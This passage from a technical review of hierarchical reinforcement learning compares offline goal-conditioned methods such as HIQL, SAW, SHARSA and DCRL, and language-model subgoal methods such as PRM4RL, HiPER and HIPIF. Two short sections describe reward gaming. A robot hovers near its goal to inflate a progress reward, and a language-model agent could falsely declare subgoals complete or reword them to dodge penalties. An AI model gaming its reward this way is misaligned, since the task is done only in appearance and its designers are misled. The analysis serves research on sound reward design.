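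Reuse also requires skills that suit the later tasks. *Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration* (2021) trains skills in advance for robot tasks with sparse rewards. General skills allow finer control than specific ones but make learning slower, and a designer normally has to know the later task to find the right balance. Most earlier work avoided this problem by focusing on navigation, where walking skills are an obvious choice.

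A flat agent can also reuse experience, since a goal-conditioned policy trained on earlier destinations may already be able to get most of the way to a new one. An experiment would have to give such an agent the same earlier tasks, the same amount of experience and an equally good way of exploring to show that the hierarchy itself helps with transfer. Nachum and colleagues did this kind of matching for exploration on single tasks, but they did not test transfer.

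A separate argument for hierarchy is that it helps with planning, which involves computation as well as experience. An agent that predicts the result of one basic action at a time must chain 400 predictions to plan the trip to the loading bay, and errors can build up at every step. With options that last 80 steps, it needs only five predictions. Klissarov and colleagues expect this to reduce the total error if the agent's models of its options are accurate.

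Wen and colleagues also calculated how much computation options can save when the agent already knows the map. The agent first computes a few options for each kind of room, each based on different assumed values for the exits, and then plans using only the exits. For the building with 100 identical rooms, with four basic actions and four options per room, their formulas imply about 150 times less computation than planning over every position. The resulting plan is close to optimal only if the assumed exit values are close to the true ones.

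## Hierarchies trained on recorded data, 2023 to 2026

Nachum and colleagues attributed most of the advantage of hierarchical agents on the ant tasks to better exploration. Researchers can look for other advantages using offline learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and can't try anything new before the test. If a hierarchical agent does better than a flat agent trained on the same recordings, exploration can't be the reason.

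The recordings need no task reward. As in hindsight relabeling, the agent treats later states in a recording as goals, and it learns to get from one state to another in as few steps as possible. In the test, it receives a goal and succeeds only if it reaches that goal.

### Mazes, cubes and puzzles

Many recent comparisons use a benchmark that Park, Frans and colleagues introduced in *OGBench* (2024). It has 85 datasets from eight kinds of simulated environment, including these three:

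- In the mazes, a simple point, an ant robot or a humanoid robot has to reach a given place. The longest humanoid route takes about 3,000 steps, compared with about 400 for the longest task in an older set of ant mazes.
- In the cube tasks, a robot arm has to move or stack up to four cubes to match a given arrangement.
- In the puzzles, the arm has to press buttons to produce a given pattern of colours. They follow the game Lights Out, in which pressing a button also changes its neighbours. The largest puzzle has 24 buttons and, as *Occupancy Reward Shaping* (2026) notes, up to 2²⁴ patterns, or about 16.8 million.

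A scripted program made the recordings without knowing the test goals. It walked to random places, moved random cubes or pressed random buttons. Where no single recording leads from the start to the goal, the agent has to join pieces of different recordings, which researchers call stitching. Each task has five test goals, and the score is the average success rate.

### One value function, two policies

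*HIQL* (Park, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) learns a single value function V(s, g), with a reward of −1 for every step before the goal. For each recorded step from s to s′, it moves V(s, g) towards −1 + γV(s′, g), giving upward corrections more weight than downward ones. The estimates therefore favour the better recorded outcomes, and training never requires estimating the value of an action that isn't in the recordings.

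HIQL then trains two policies by weighted imitation. The manager learns to propose the place sₖ that a recording reached k steps after s. Each example has the weight

exp(β [V(sₖ, g) − V(s, g)])

which is larger if sₖ is closer to the final goal. The worker learns to copy the recorded action, with the weight

exp(β [V(s₁, sₖ) − V(s, sₖ)])

where s₁ is the state one step later. This weight is larger if the action made progress towards sₖ. The constant β sets how strongly both policies favour progress.

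Suppose the goal is 500 steps away and γ is 0.99. The value of being T steps away is −(1 − 0.99ᵀ)/(1 − 0.99), which is about −99.3 for 500 steps. A flat agent has to compare the results of single steps, while a manager with k = 25 compares places 25 steps forward and 25 steps back. The last column shows how much more strongly each policy copies the better choice when β is 3:

| Comparison | Difference in value | Ratio of weights |
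|---|---|---|
| Flat agent: 499 or 501 steps from the goal | 0.013 | 1.04 |
| Manager: 475 or 525 steps from the goal | 0.33 | 2.7 |
| Worker: 24 or 26 steps from the subgoal | 1.56 | 109 |

An error of only 0.1, about a thousandth of the value, in one of the flat agent's two estimates is enough to make the wrong step look better. The same error would not mislead the manager or the worker. Park and colleagues call this a difference in signal-to-noise ratio.

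Park and colleagues also calculated how often each agent would go the wrong way, without discounting, if errors grew in proportion to distance, as Ke and colleagues later assumed. With a goal 500 steps away and errors of 1%, the formulas give 39% for the flat agent and less than one in a million for the hierarchy. With errors of 10%, the flat agent goes wrong 49% of the time, but the upper bound for the hierarchy is 53%, so the formulas no longer guarantee that the hierarchy does better. The calculation also assumes that errors in neighbouring states are independent, which Park and colleagues acknowledge might not hold for a smooth neural network. If neighbouring errors are similar, they partly cancel when the agent compares those states, and the flat agent does better than the formula suggests.

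HIQL succeeded 88% and 86% of the time on two datasets for a large ant maze, compared with 51% and 57% for a flat agent that learned values in a similar way. Another test, in mazes seen through images, checked the explanation more directly by measuring how often each agent picked the right action. When the goal was at least 50 steps away in an unfamiliar maze, HIQL was right 59.9% of the time and the flat agent 47.5%. An agent whose manager looked only one step ahead was right 47.2% of the time, so a second level did not help unless its subgoals were farther away. HIQL's results varied by about 10 points between runs.

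Only the worker needs the robot's recorded actions for training, so the value function and the manager could also learn from video. When Park and colleagues removed the actions from three quarters of the recordings, HIQL still scored higher on six datasets than the earlier methods did with all the actions.

HIQL overestimates values in unpredictable environments because its value function can't distinguish the effect of an action from luck. If a robot slips and happens to land closer to the goal, HIQL computes values as if the robot could repeat that result.

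### Good examples are easier to find for near goals

Zhou and Kao tested whether the clearer signal fully explains HIQL's success. They built a flat agent with a single policy that receives only the final goal, but trained it by scoring each recorded action on its progress towards a manager's subgoal. On a large ant maze, HIQL succeeded 90% of the time, their agent 55%, and a plain flat agent 16%. The clearer signal closed a little over half of the gap between the plain flat agent and HIQL.

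Zhou and Kao traced the rest to the examples each policy learns from. HIQL trains its worker on places reached a few steps later in the recording, and the recorded actions are usually good ways to reach them. Those actions were much less suitable for reaching the subgoals that the manager generated.

Distant goals cause a similar problem. Suppose a robot is recorded wandering from the office to the photocopier, then the kitchen, and eventually the loading bay. Most of its actions are good ways to reach its position 25 steps later, but few are good ways to reach the loading bay, because it wasn't heading there. There are also far more distant goals than near ones, so the recordings contain few good examples for each distant one.

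Their own method, SAW, uses this insight to train one flat policy:

1. It learns a value function in the same way as HIQL.
2. It trains a helper policy to reach places up to k steps ahead, much like HIQL's worker.
3. It trains the flat policy to act, when the goal is g, as the helper would act to reach a place w that the recording reached k steps later. Each example has the weight exp(β [V(w, g) − V(s, g)]), so places on the way to g count most.

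The flat policy also learns directly from the recorded actions, which helps mainly on shorter tasks that require stitching. During testing, the flat policy runs alone. SAW never has to generate a subgoal, which is difficult when a state contains many numbers.

Across 20 datasets, SAW's average success rate was 62%, compared with 50% for HIQL. SAW scored higher on 14 datasets and was at most 3 points behind on the other six. For one cube task, Zhou and Kao chose special settings that raised SAW's score from 32% to 72%. Without those settings, SAW's average would be 60%.

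| Dataset | Best other flat method | HIQL | SAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, giant maze | 16% | 65% | 73% |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 3% | 12% | 35% |
| Two cubes, exact positions | 40% | 6% | 40% |
| Two cubes, from images | 10% | 39% | 40% |
| Ant, giant maze, from images | 47% | 6% | 10% |

In the giant mazes with exact positions, an agent can evidently keep the benefit of subgoals without using any when it acts. But SAW's lead over the other flat methods may come partly from its extra network layers, which are like HIQL's and which Zhou and Kao found helped considerably in the mazes.

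HIQL did much worse than a flat agent when it received the exact positions of two cubes. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* found the same on this task, where a flat agent succeeded 50% of the time and three versions of HIQL succeeded between 0% and 3% of the time. Both results fit Hyeon and colleagues' finding that HIQL's subgoal code can leave out information the worker needs to move cubes. In the last row of the table, training the value function failed for both HIQL and SAW, so neither had a good basis for judging subgoals.

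### A thousand times more data

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* tested whether flat agents simply need more data, using up to a billion recorded steps per task, about 1,000 times the usual amount. The four tasks were rearranging eight cubes, solving a 20-button puzzle and a 24-button puzzle, and crossing the giant humanoid maze. To exclude other difficulties, the agents received exact positions instead of images, and goals that specified only what mattered, such as where the cubes should be.

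None of the four standard flat methods solved all the tasks, and none ever succeeded with eight cubes. One of them, SAC+BC, learns values and also imitates the recorded actions. On the 20-button puzzle, it scored 17%, 19%, 19% and 16% with one million, 10 million, 100 million and one billion steps of data. Nearly all its successes were on one of the five test goals. Larger networks, with up to 591 million parameters, and longer training helped on some tasks but did not solve the problem. The same methods generally improved with more data on tasks with two cubes or 16 buttons, so the way the program collected its recordings probably did not cause the failures.

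The study's explanation is that errors build up as value passes back from one estimate to the next. It tested this on a version of the combination lock in which a wrong choice sends the agent back to the start and every step costs 1. The data covered every position, so the agents did not have to explore. Suppose the lock has 4,096 positions and every update makes the value 0.01 too high. With one-step updates, value takes 4,096 updates to reach the start, and the error there grows to about 41. With 64-step returns, it takes 64 updates, and the error is 0.64.

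In the experiment, the success rate of one-step Q-learning fell faster than that of 64-step Q-learning as the lock got longer. Both agents matched their immediate learning targets about equally well, but the one-step agent's value estimates were much less accurate, especially in states far from the end. Changing the learning rate or network size made little difference. The test favored n-step returns in one respect, because the 64-step agent's data consisted of runs of 64 correct or 64 incorrect choices, whereas real recordings mix the two.

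### What n-step returns bring and what a manager adds

The study also introduced SHARSA, which shortens the horizon for both learning values and choosing actions. It has three parts:

1. A manager learns to propose places that recordings reached n steps later on the way to a given goal. It can represent several different proposals instead of averaging them.
2. A worker learns to copy the recorded actions that led to such places.
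3. A value function uses n-step returns to estimate how good each proposed place is for reaching the final goal.

When SHARSA acts, the manager generates 32 candidate subgoals, the agent picks the one with the highest value, and the worker tries to reach it. In Double SHARSA, the worker also generates 32 candidate actions, and the agent picks the best using a second value function. In both methods, n is 50 for the cubes and the maze and 25 for the puzzles.

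The table gives success rates with 100 million recorded steps:

| Method | What it shortens | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Humanoid maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat imitation | Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| SAC+BC | Nothing | 0% | 19% | 14% | 36% |
| SAC+BC with n-step returns | Value learning | 0% | 71% | 21% | 91% |
| Two-level imitation | Choosing actions | 26% | 6% | 4% | 27% |
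| HIQL | Choosing actions | 8% | 9% | 9% | 76% |
| SHARSA | Both | 36% | 96% | 64% | 53% |
| Double SHARSA | Both | 22% | 94% | 72% | 68% |

Adding n-step returns to SAC+BC, while keeping the same network size and kind of objective, raised success on the 20-button puzzle from 19% to 71% without adding a manager. In the humanoid maze, n-step returns made the flat agent the best in the table.

The study's strongest evidence for a manager comes from the task with eight cubes, where n-step returns did not help the flat agent but a second level helped even without value learning. Two-level imitation succeeded 26% of the time, while flat imitation never succeeded. Choosing the next arrangement of the cubes and then working out how to produce it seems to be much easier than learning a single rule that maps the final arrangement to the arm's movements.

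The puzzle results are harder to interpret. SHARSA clearly beats the flat agent with n-step returns, but it also chooses the best of 32 proposals and learns values differently. No flat agent in the comparison both uses n-step returns and chooses among proposals this way, so the manager may not account for the whole difference.

The amount of data also changes which method scores best. In the humanoid maze, double SHARSA scored 53% with one million steps, while the flat agent with n-step returns scored 1%. The two were about level at ten million steps, and the flat agent was well ahead at 100 million. On the puzzles, plain SAC+BC was better than SHARSA with one million steps and much worse with ten million. However, the researchers tuned each method for the billion-step datasets, so unsuitable settings may explain some of the poor results with little data.

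Even when trained on the largest datasets, of a billion steps, SHARSA had a success rate of 21% with eight cubes, lower than when trained on 100 million steps. One of the five test goals for the 24-button puzzle was never solved by any method.

### Newer flat and hierarchical methods

Results from 2026 do not consistently favour either design. In the giant humanoid maze, with the standard dataset and goals given as complete states, Ke and colleagues' hierarchical method scored 42%, compared with the 35% that Zhou and Kao had reported for SAW. But on a version of the dataset that requires stitching, Ke and colleagues' method and all six methods they compared it with scored 0%.

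SHARSA has also worked less well outside the original study's conditions. *QHyer* (2026) adapted it to the standard benchmark, where SHARSA solved the 24-button puzzle 12.1% of the time. *QHyer* attributes such results to SHARSA's dependence on simplified goals or very large datasets.

The strongest challenge to hierarchical methods comes from a flat agent called DCRL, which Jeon and Lee (2026) describe in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*. Its values have the form γ to the power of the number of steps, so the value of a route is the product of the values of its two halves:

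V(s, g) = V(s, w) × V(w, g)

DCRL splits a recorded stretch at its midpoint and keeps halving the pieces until each is a single step. It then learns values for the shortest pieces first, multiplying the values of two halves to get the value of the whole. With γ = 0.99, a single step has a value of 0.99, two steps have 0.99² ≈ 0.980, and four steps have 0.980² ≈ 0.961. A stretch of 1,024 steps takes ten rounds of combination, compared with 1,024 rounds of passing value back for one-step updates and about 20 for 50-step returns.

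This part of the method learns only how long the recorded route was, including any detours. DCRL therefore also uses n-step returns to find shorter routes that combine different recordings. Removing either part lowered performance. On the five hardest long tasks in Jeon and Lee's comparison, DCRL averaged 64%, compared with 55% for the best of the earlier methods, which included both hierarchical and flat ones.

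DCRL has no manager, but it uses midpoints to learn values much as a hierarchy uses subgoals to choose actions. SAW uses subgoals during training but not when it acts. The evidence from recorded data therefore supports shorter horizons more strongly than it supports hierarchy. Using a manager and a worker is one way to shorten the horizon, and it succeeded with eight cubes, where longer returns alone had failed.

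## Language models that write or follow subgoals, 2022 to 2026

A pretrained language model can propose subgoals before an agent has found any reward. Methods that look for bottlenecks, such as doorways, need experience from both sides of one before they can identify it. A language model has learned from many descriptions of people fetching keys to open doors, so it can suggest "pick up the key" from a description of the room. The suggestion is only text, so the agent still needs a test of whether it has the key and a policy for getting it.

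In SayCan (2022), the language model only chose among skills that a robot had already learned. Researchers have since used language models to write the rewards that another policy learns from, and have trained language models to pursue subgoals of their own.

### Rewards written by a language model

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, ask GPT-4o for a short program. It contains a list of subtasks, a test that works out the current subtask from the state, and a progress function Φ. This function counts the completed subtasks and adds the completed fraction of the current one, so a robot halfway through its third subtask has a progress of 2.5. Their method, PRM4RL, pays the robot

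γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + a bonus for success

The added reward has the potential-based form of Ng and colleagues, so it doesn't change which behaviour is best. PRM4RL uses a single policy and no manager. The policy receives the name of the current subtask as an extra input, much as Toro Icarte and colleagues' flat agents received the current stage.

The tests covered 15 simulated robot-arm tasks, such as closing a drawer or lifting a cube, with five runs each. On nearly all of them, PRM4RL did better than methods using rewards only for finished subtasks, rewards that a language model wrote for the whole task at once, or rewards written by experts. On two of the hardest tasks, taking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, PRM4RL nearly always succeeded, while the baselines succeeded less than 15% of the time.

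Most of the gain came from the reward. Adding the subtask names to the expert-written reward made little difference. Without the names, PRM4RL learned more slowly but still beat the whole-task rewards. The names mattered more when the trained policy was applied to a new task.

In another test, the robot gamed its progress reward. Zhang and colleagues rewarded it with Φ itself at every step instead of the change in Φ, and its success rate rose and then fell while its total reward kept rising. A sample program for a pick-and-place task shows how this could happen. If the object starts 0.35 units from the goal and the robot holds it just outside the success radius of 0.07, its progress, Φ, is about 2.8. When the object arrives, the program sets Φ to 1. The robot therefore receives almost three times as much reward per step for hovering as for finishing. If it is rewarded for changes in Φ instead,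 with a discount of 0.99, hovering gives it a reward of −0.028 per step.

It is less clear how much GPT-4o contributed from its own knowledge. The prompt lists the positions of the gripper, object and goal. It also includes suggested subtasks ("move to object", "grasp object" and "move to goal") and typical ways to measure progress. GPT-4o's plan for the pick-and-place task was these three subtasks plus "release object". Most of the tasks come from a benchmark that has been open source since 2019, so the benchmark's code may also have been in GPT-4o's training data.

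Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2026), in *Skill-Latent Rewards*, chose tasks that ordinary text describes just as well. In DoorKey, an agent on a small grid has to pick up a key, open a locked door and reach a goal, with a reward only at the end. Unlock-to-Unlock has two keys and two doors. Their method, SKILL-LR, works in four steps:

1. A language model proposes several lists of subgoals. SKILL-LR trains an agent with each list and keeps the list that earns the most.
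2. A vision-language model, CLIP, recognises the current subgoal from the image.
3. The language model writes several reward functions that depend on the current subgoal, and picks one after the system has checked them in the environment.
4. Another network learns to predict the total return from that function's output. The agent earns the change in this prediction at every step.

On DoorKey, over four runs, SKILL-LR learned faster than PPO, a standard flat algorithm that used only the task reward. It also learned faster than a version of itself whose reward function covered the whole task, so tying the reward to the current subgoal seems to have helped. But some baselines ended up about 5% ahead. On Unlock-to-Unlock, SKILL-LR did best over three runs, but numerical errors stopped one baseline in every run and two others in two runs each. PPO was the only baseline that trained successfully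 every time.

SKILL-LR still relies on a designer's knowledge. CLIP learned to recognise the subgoals from labels that a hand-coded program derived from the simulator's internal state. The program labels every state "pick up key" until the agent holds the key, then "open door" until the door is open. A designer who writes this program has already written most of a reward machine. The experiments did not include a PPO agent with the same labels and a fixed reward for each stage. That comparison would have shown what the language model's reward function added.

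Neither paper tests a task with unfamiliar rules, such as a door that opens only when the agent puts the key down. A language model's first suggestions would probably be less useful on such a task.

### A language model as the agent

ALFWorld is a text simulation of a household, where a typical task is to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet. Each turn, the language model writes a command such as "go to fridge 1" and reads the result. It earns a reward only if it finishes the task within 50 turns. The model generates each command as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, so one attempt can involve thousands of small decisions. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that nearly all methods for training language models evaluate these decisions by the outcome of the whole attempt.

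*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) divides a task into turns. Its high level is a network that learns the value of whole messages from stored experience but sets no subgoals. The language model learns to write each message token by token, and its only reward comes at the end of the message, based on that value. If an attempt has 20 turns of 50 tokens, learning has to carry the task reward back over 20 decisions instead of 1,000. ArCHer needed about 100 times less experience than PPO, though part of that gain may come from reusing old experience, which PPO can't do.

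Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HiPER*, added subgoals. A single language model acts as both manager and worker. At every turn it writes, in this order:

1. KEEP or SWITCH, to say whether it will keep its current subgoal
2. the subgoal, copied from the previous turn after KEEP and newly written after SWITCH
3. one command

In one run, the model generated the subgoal "find and cool a cup" and kept that subgoal while searching three countertops. Once it had the cup, it switched to "cool the cup and put it in a cabinet", and after cooling the cup, to "put the cooled cup in cabinet".

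HiPER gives separate credit for the three decisions. Let V(s) be the value of choosing a new subgoal in state s, and Q(s, o) the value of continuing with subgoal o. In the simplest version of the method, if the next switch comes k turns later in state sₖ, the credit for a command is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(sₖ) − Q(s, o)

The credit for a subgoal depends on how the return that follows it compares with V(s) when the subgoal is chosen. The credit for switching depends on V(s) − Q(s, o), the option-critic advantage with its sign reversed.

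Suppose continuing with "find and cool a cup" is worth 6, and choosing a new subgoal is worth 7. The difference of 1 makes SWITCH more likely. If the model switches and its next commands lead to a state worth 8, those commands can get credit even if the model later drops the cup. Peng and colleagues proved that, with perfect value estimates, the credit for commands is never noisier than credit computed without levels.

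HiPER gives the model credit for leaving the task in a good state when it next switches subgoals, whether or not it has done what the current subgoal described. It gives no separate reward for reaching the subgoal. This avoids the problem of workers reaching their subgoals in ways that harm the rest of the task.

### Prompt, credit or hierarchy

Peng and colleagues also trained flat methods with HiPER's prompt, so those models wrote subgoals too. The table gives ALFWorld success rates for a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged over three runs. The standard prompt asks for reasoning and then a command. GRPO compares whole attempts at the same task, while GiGPO also compares single turns that start from the same state.

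| Training method | Standard prompt | Subgoal prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| HiPER | – | 95.3% |

The subgoal prompt raised PPO's result by 13 points without changing how PPO assigns credit. Finer credit assignment helped more, since GiGPO beat GRPO by about 16 points with the standard prompt and 21 with the subgoal prompt. The subgoal prompt did not help GRPO, which may mean that writing subgoals helps only if the training method gives good turns more credit than bad ones.

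With the same subgoal prompt, HiPER leads GiGPO by 4.2 points, not much more than the variation between GiGPO's runs. On tasks with two objects to find and put away, GiGPO with this prompt was slightly ahead, at 92.9% compared with 91.3%. A larger 7-billion-parameter model reached 97.4% with HiPER and 90.8% with GiGPO, but GiGPO used the standard prompt in that comparison.

HiPER also subtracts a small penalty from the reward whenever the model chooses KEEP, to stop it from holding one subgoal for the whole task. Its success rate was 95.3% with a penalty of 0.3 but 76.6% without one, which is lower than the 81.3% that PPO reached with the same prompt and no penalty. The experiments therefore don't show that hierarchical credit helps by itself.

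*HIPIF* (Diao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shortens the growing history that a language model has to read. Before each command, the model writes whether it has completed its subgoal. If so, the system replaces the record of that stage with just the subgoal and the last observation, and the model writes a new subgoal. During training, the model receives a penalty of 0.1 for each of several clear errors, such as naming no object or place that exists in the environment, or getting the same result from the same command a third time within a subgoal.

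These are the success rates for a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Version | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99.2% | 68.8% | 71.5% |
| No written check or reflection | 93.8% | 61.2% | 66.4% |
| No penalties for errors within the task | 91.4% | 62.8% | 69.2% |
| No subgoals or shortened history | 87.5% | 59.9% | 63.5% |

The last row removes both the subgoals and the shortened history, so either could explain the benefit. Testing a flat agent with a shortened history would separate the two effects. The same test on a smaller model is unreliable because its ALFWorld results match those listed for PPO in every category, which suggests a copying error.

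With a 3-billion-parameter model, HIPIF scored 96.1% on ALFWorld and GiGPO scored 93.8%, a difference of about three of the 134 test tasks. The gap was wider on ScienceWorld, where HIPIF scored 64.8% and GiGPO 58.1%. An earlier design with subgoals and a shortened history, trained with GRPO's coarser credit assignment, did worse than GiGPO on all three benchmarks. Adding GiGPO's credit assignment to HIPIF raised its ScienceWorld score to 67.4%, so the two methods partly complement each other.

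Diao and colleagues also ran HiPER, which scored 88.3% on ALFWorld, lower than GiGPO. Peng and colleagues had found that HiPER scored higher than GiGPO. One possible reason for the difference is that Peng and colleagues gave the model a list of the commands available at each turn, while Diao and colleagues gave it only templates such as "take (object) from (place)".

On this evidence, finer credit assignment accounts for the largest part of the gains on ALFWorld, and writing down subgoals adds less. A flat training method can use both, so the case for hierarchical credit assignment is weaker than HiPER's headline results suggest.

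### Who decides that a subgoal is done

In PRM4RL, a program decides when a subtask is complete, so the robot can't declare success itself, but it can exploit a loose test. The sample pick-and-place program counts an object as grasped once it is higher than where it started, so an object that the arm has knocked into the air would also pass.

In HiPER and HIPIF, the acting model decides when to move to the next subgoal. If it also earned a reward for each completed subgoal, it could collect that reward by declaring a subgoal complete at every turn. Neither method gives such a reward, and Diao and colleagues penalise only clear errors, partly to reduce the risk of gaming.

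Both methods still give the model some reason to move on from a subgoal too soon. The run with the cup contains seven KEEP decisions. At a penalty of 0.3 each, they would subtract 2.1, compared with a reward of 10 for success. The model could avoid these penalties by rewording its subgoal every turn. HIPIF counts repeated commands only within one subgoal, so declaring the subgoal complete resets the count.

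HiPER's model switched subgoals more often early in training, then settled into keeping them for several turns. But in the run with the cup, it dropped "find and cool a cup" before cooling the cup. This did no harm because the next subgoal included the cooling. In a shopping task, the model switched to a subgoal that was almost the same as the old one.

Diao and colleagues describe a more serious mistake by a version of HIPIF without the written check. Its task was to put two rolls of toilet paper in a toilet. After putting the first one there, it searched a countertop and found no toilet paper. It still moved on to the subgoal of putting the second roll in the toilet, and it failed the task.

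Neither paper measures how often the model is right when it moves on from a subgoal. The drop from 99.2% to 93.8% without HIPIF's written check is only indirect evidence, because the check also includes reasoning about what to do next. Researchers could measure this accuracy directly in ALFWorld by comparing the model's decisions to move on with the simulator's record of where each object is and whether it is clean, hot or cold.

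### Subgoals without words

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, looked for multi-step behaviour inside a model instead of prompting for it. They trained sequence models, which work on the same principle as language models, to predict the next action in recordings of agents visiting coloured places in a given order. The recordings came from a grid world and the ant robot and contained no rewards or subgoal labels.

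A simple classifier could read the current subgoal from the grid model's internal activations, although the model had learned only to predict single steps. The researchers could also steer the models by replacing e, the list of activations halfway through the network, with e + Ue, where U is a matrix trained for one subgoal. Switching between these matrices in the right order let the models complete sequences of places that were in new orders and longer than any in the recordings.

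A second network then learned, without labels, to produce such matrices and to decide when to change them. During training, it received each full recording, including the agent's later actions. For reinforcement learning, Kobayashi and colleagues treated the original model as part of the environment and trained a policy to choose among the internal behaviours, each lasting many actions. This policy learned sparse-reward tasks on which ordinary reinforcement learning over single actions failed. It also outperformed CompILE, an earlier hierarchical method.

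This result is stronger evidence for multi-step decisions than the ALFWorld results, because no subgoal prompt could explain the gain. But Kobayashi and colleagues built the tasks from a fixed set of subgoals that all appeared in the recordings, so the policy had to find the right order for behaviours the model had already learned. The experiments also did not include a model trained on text.
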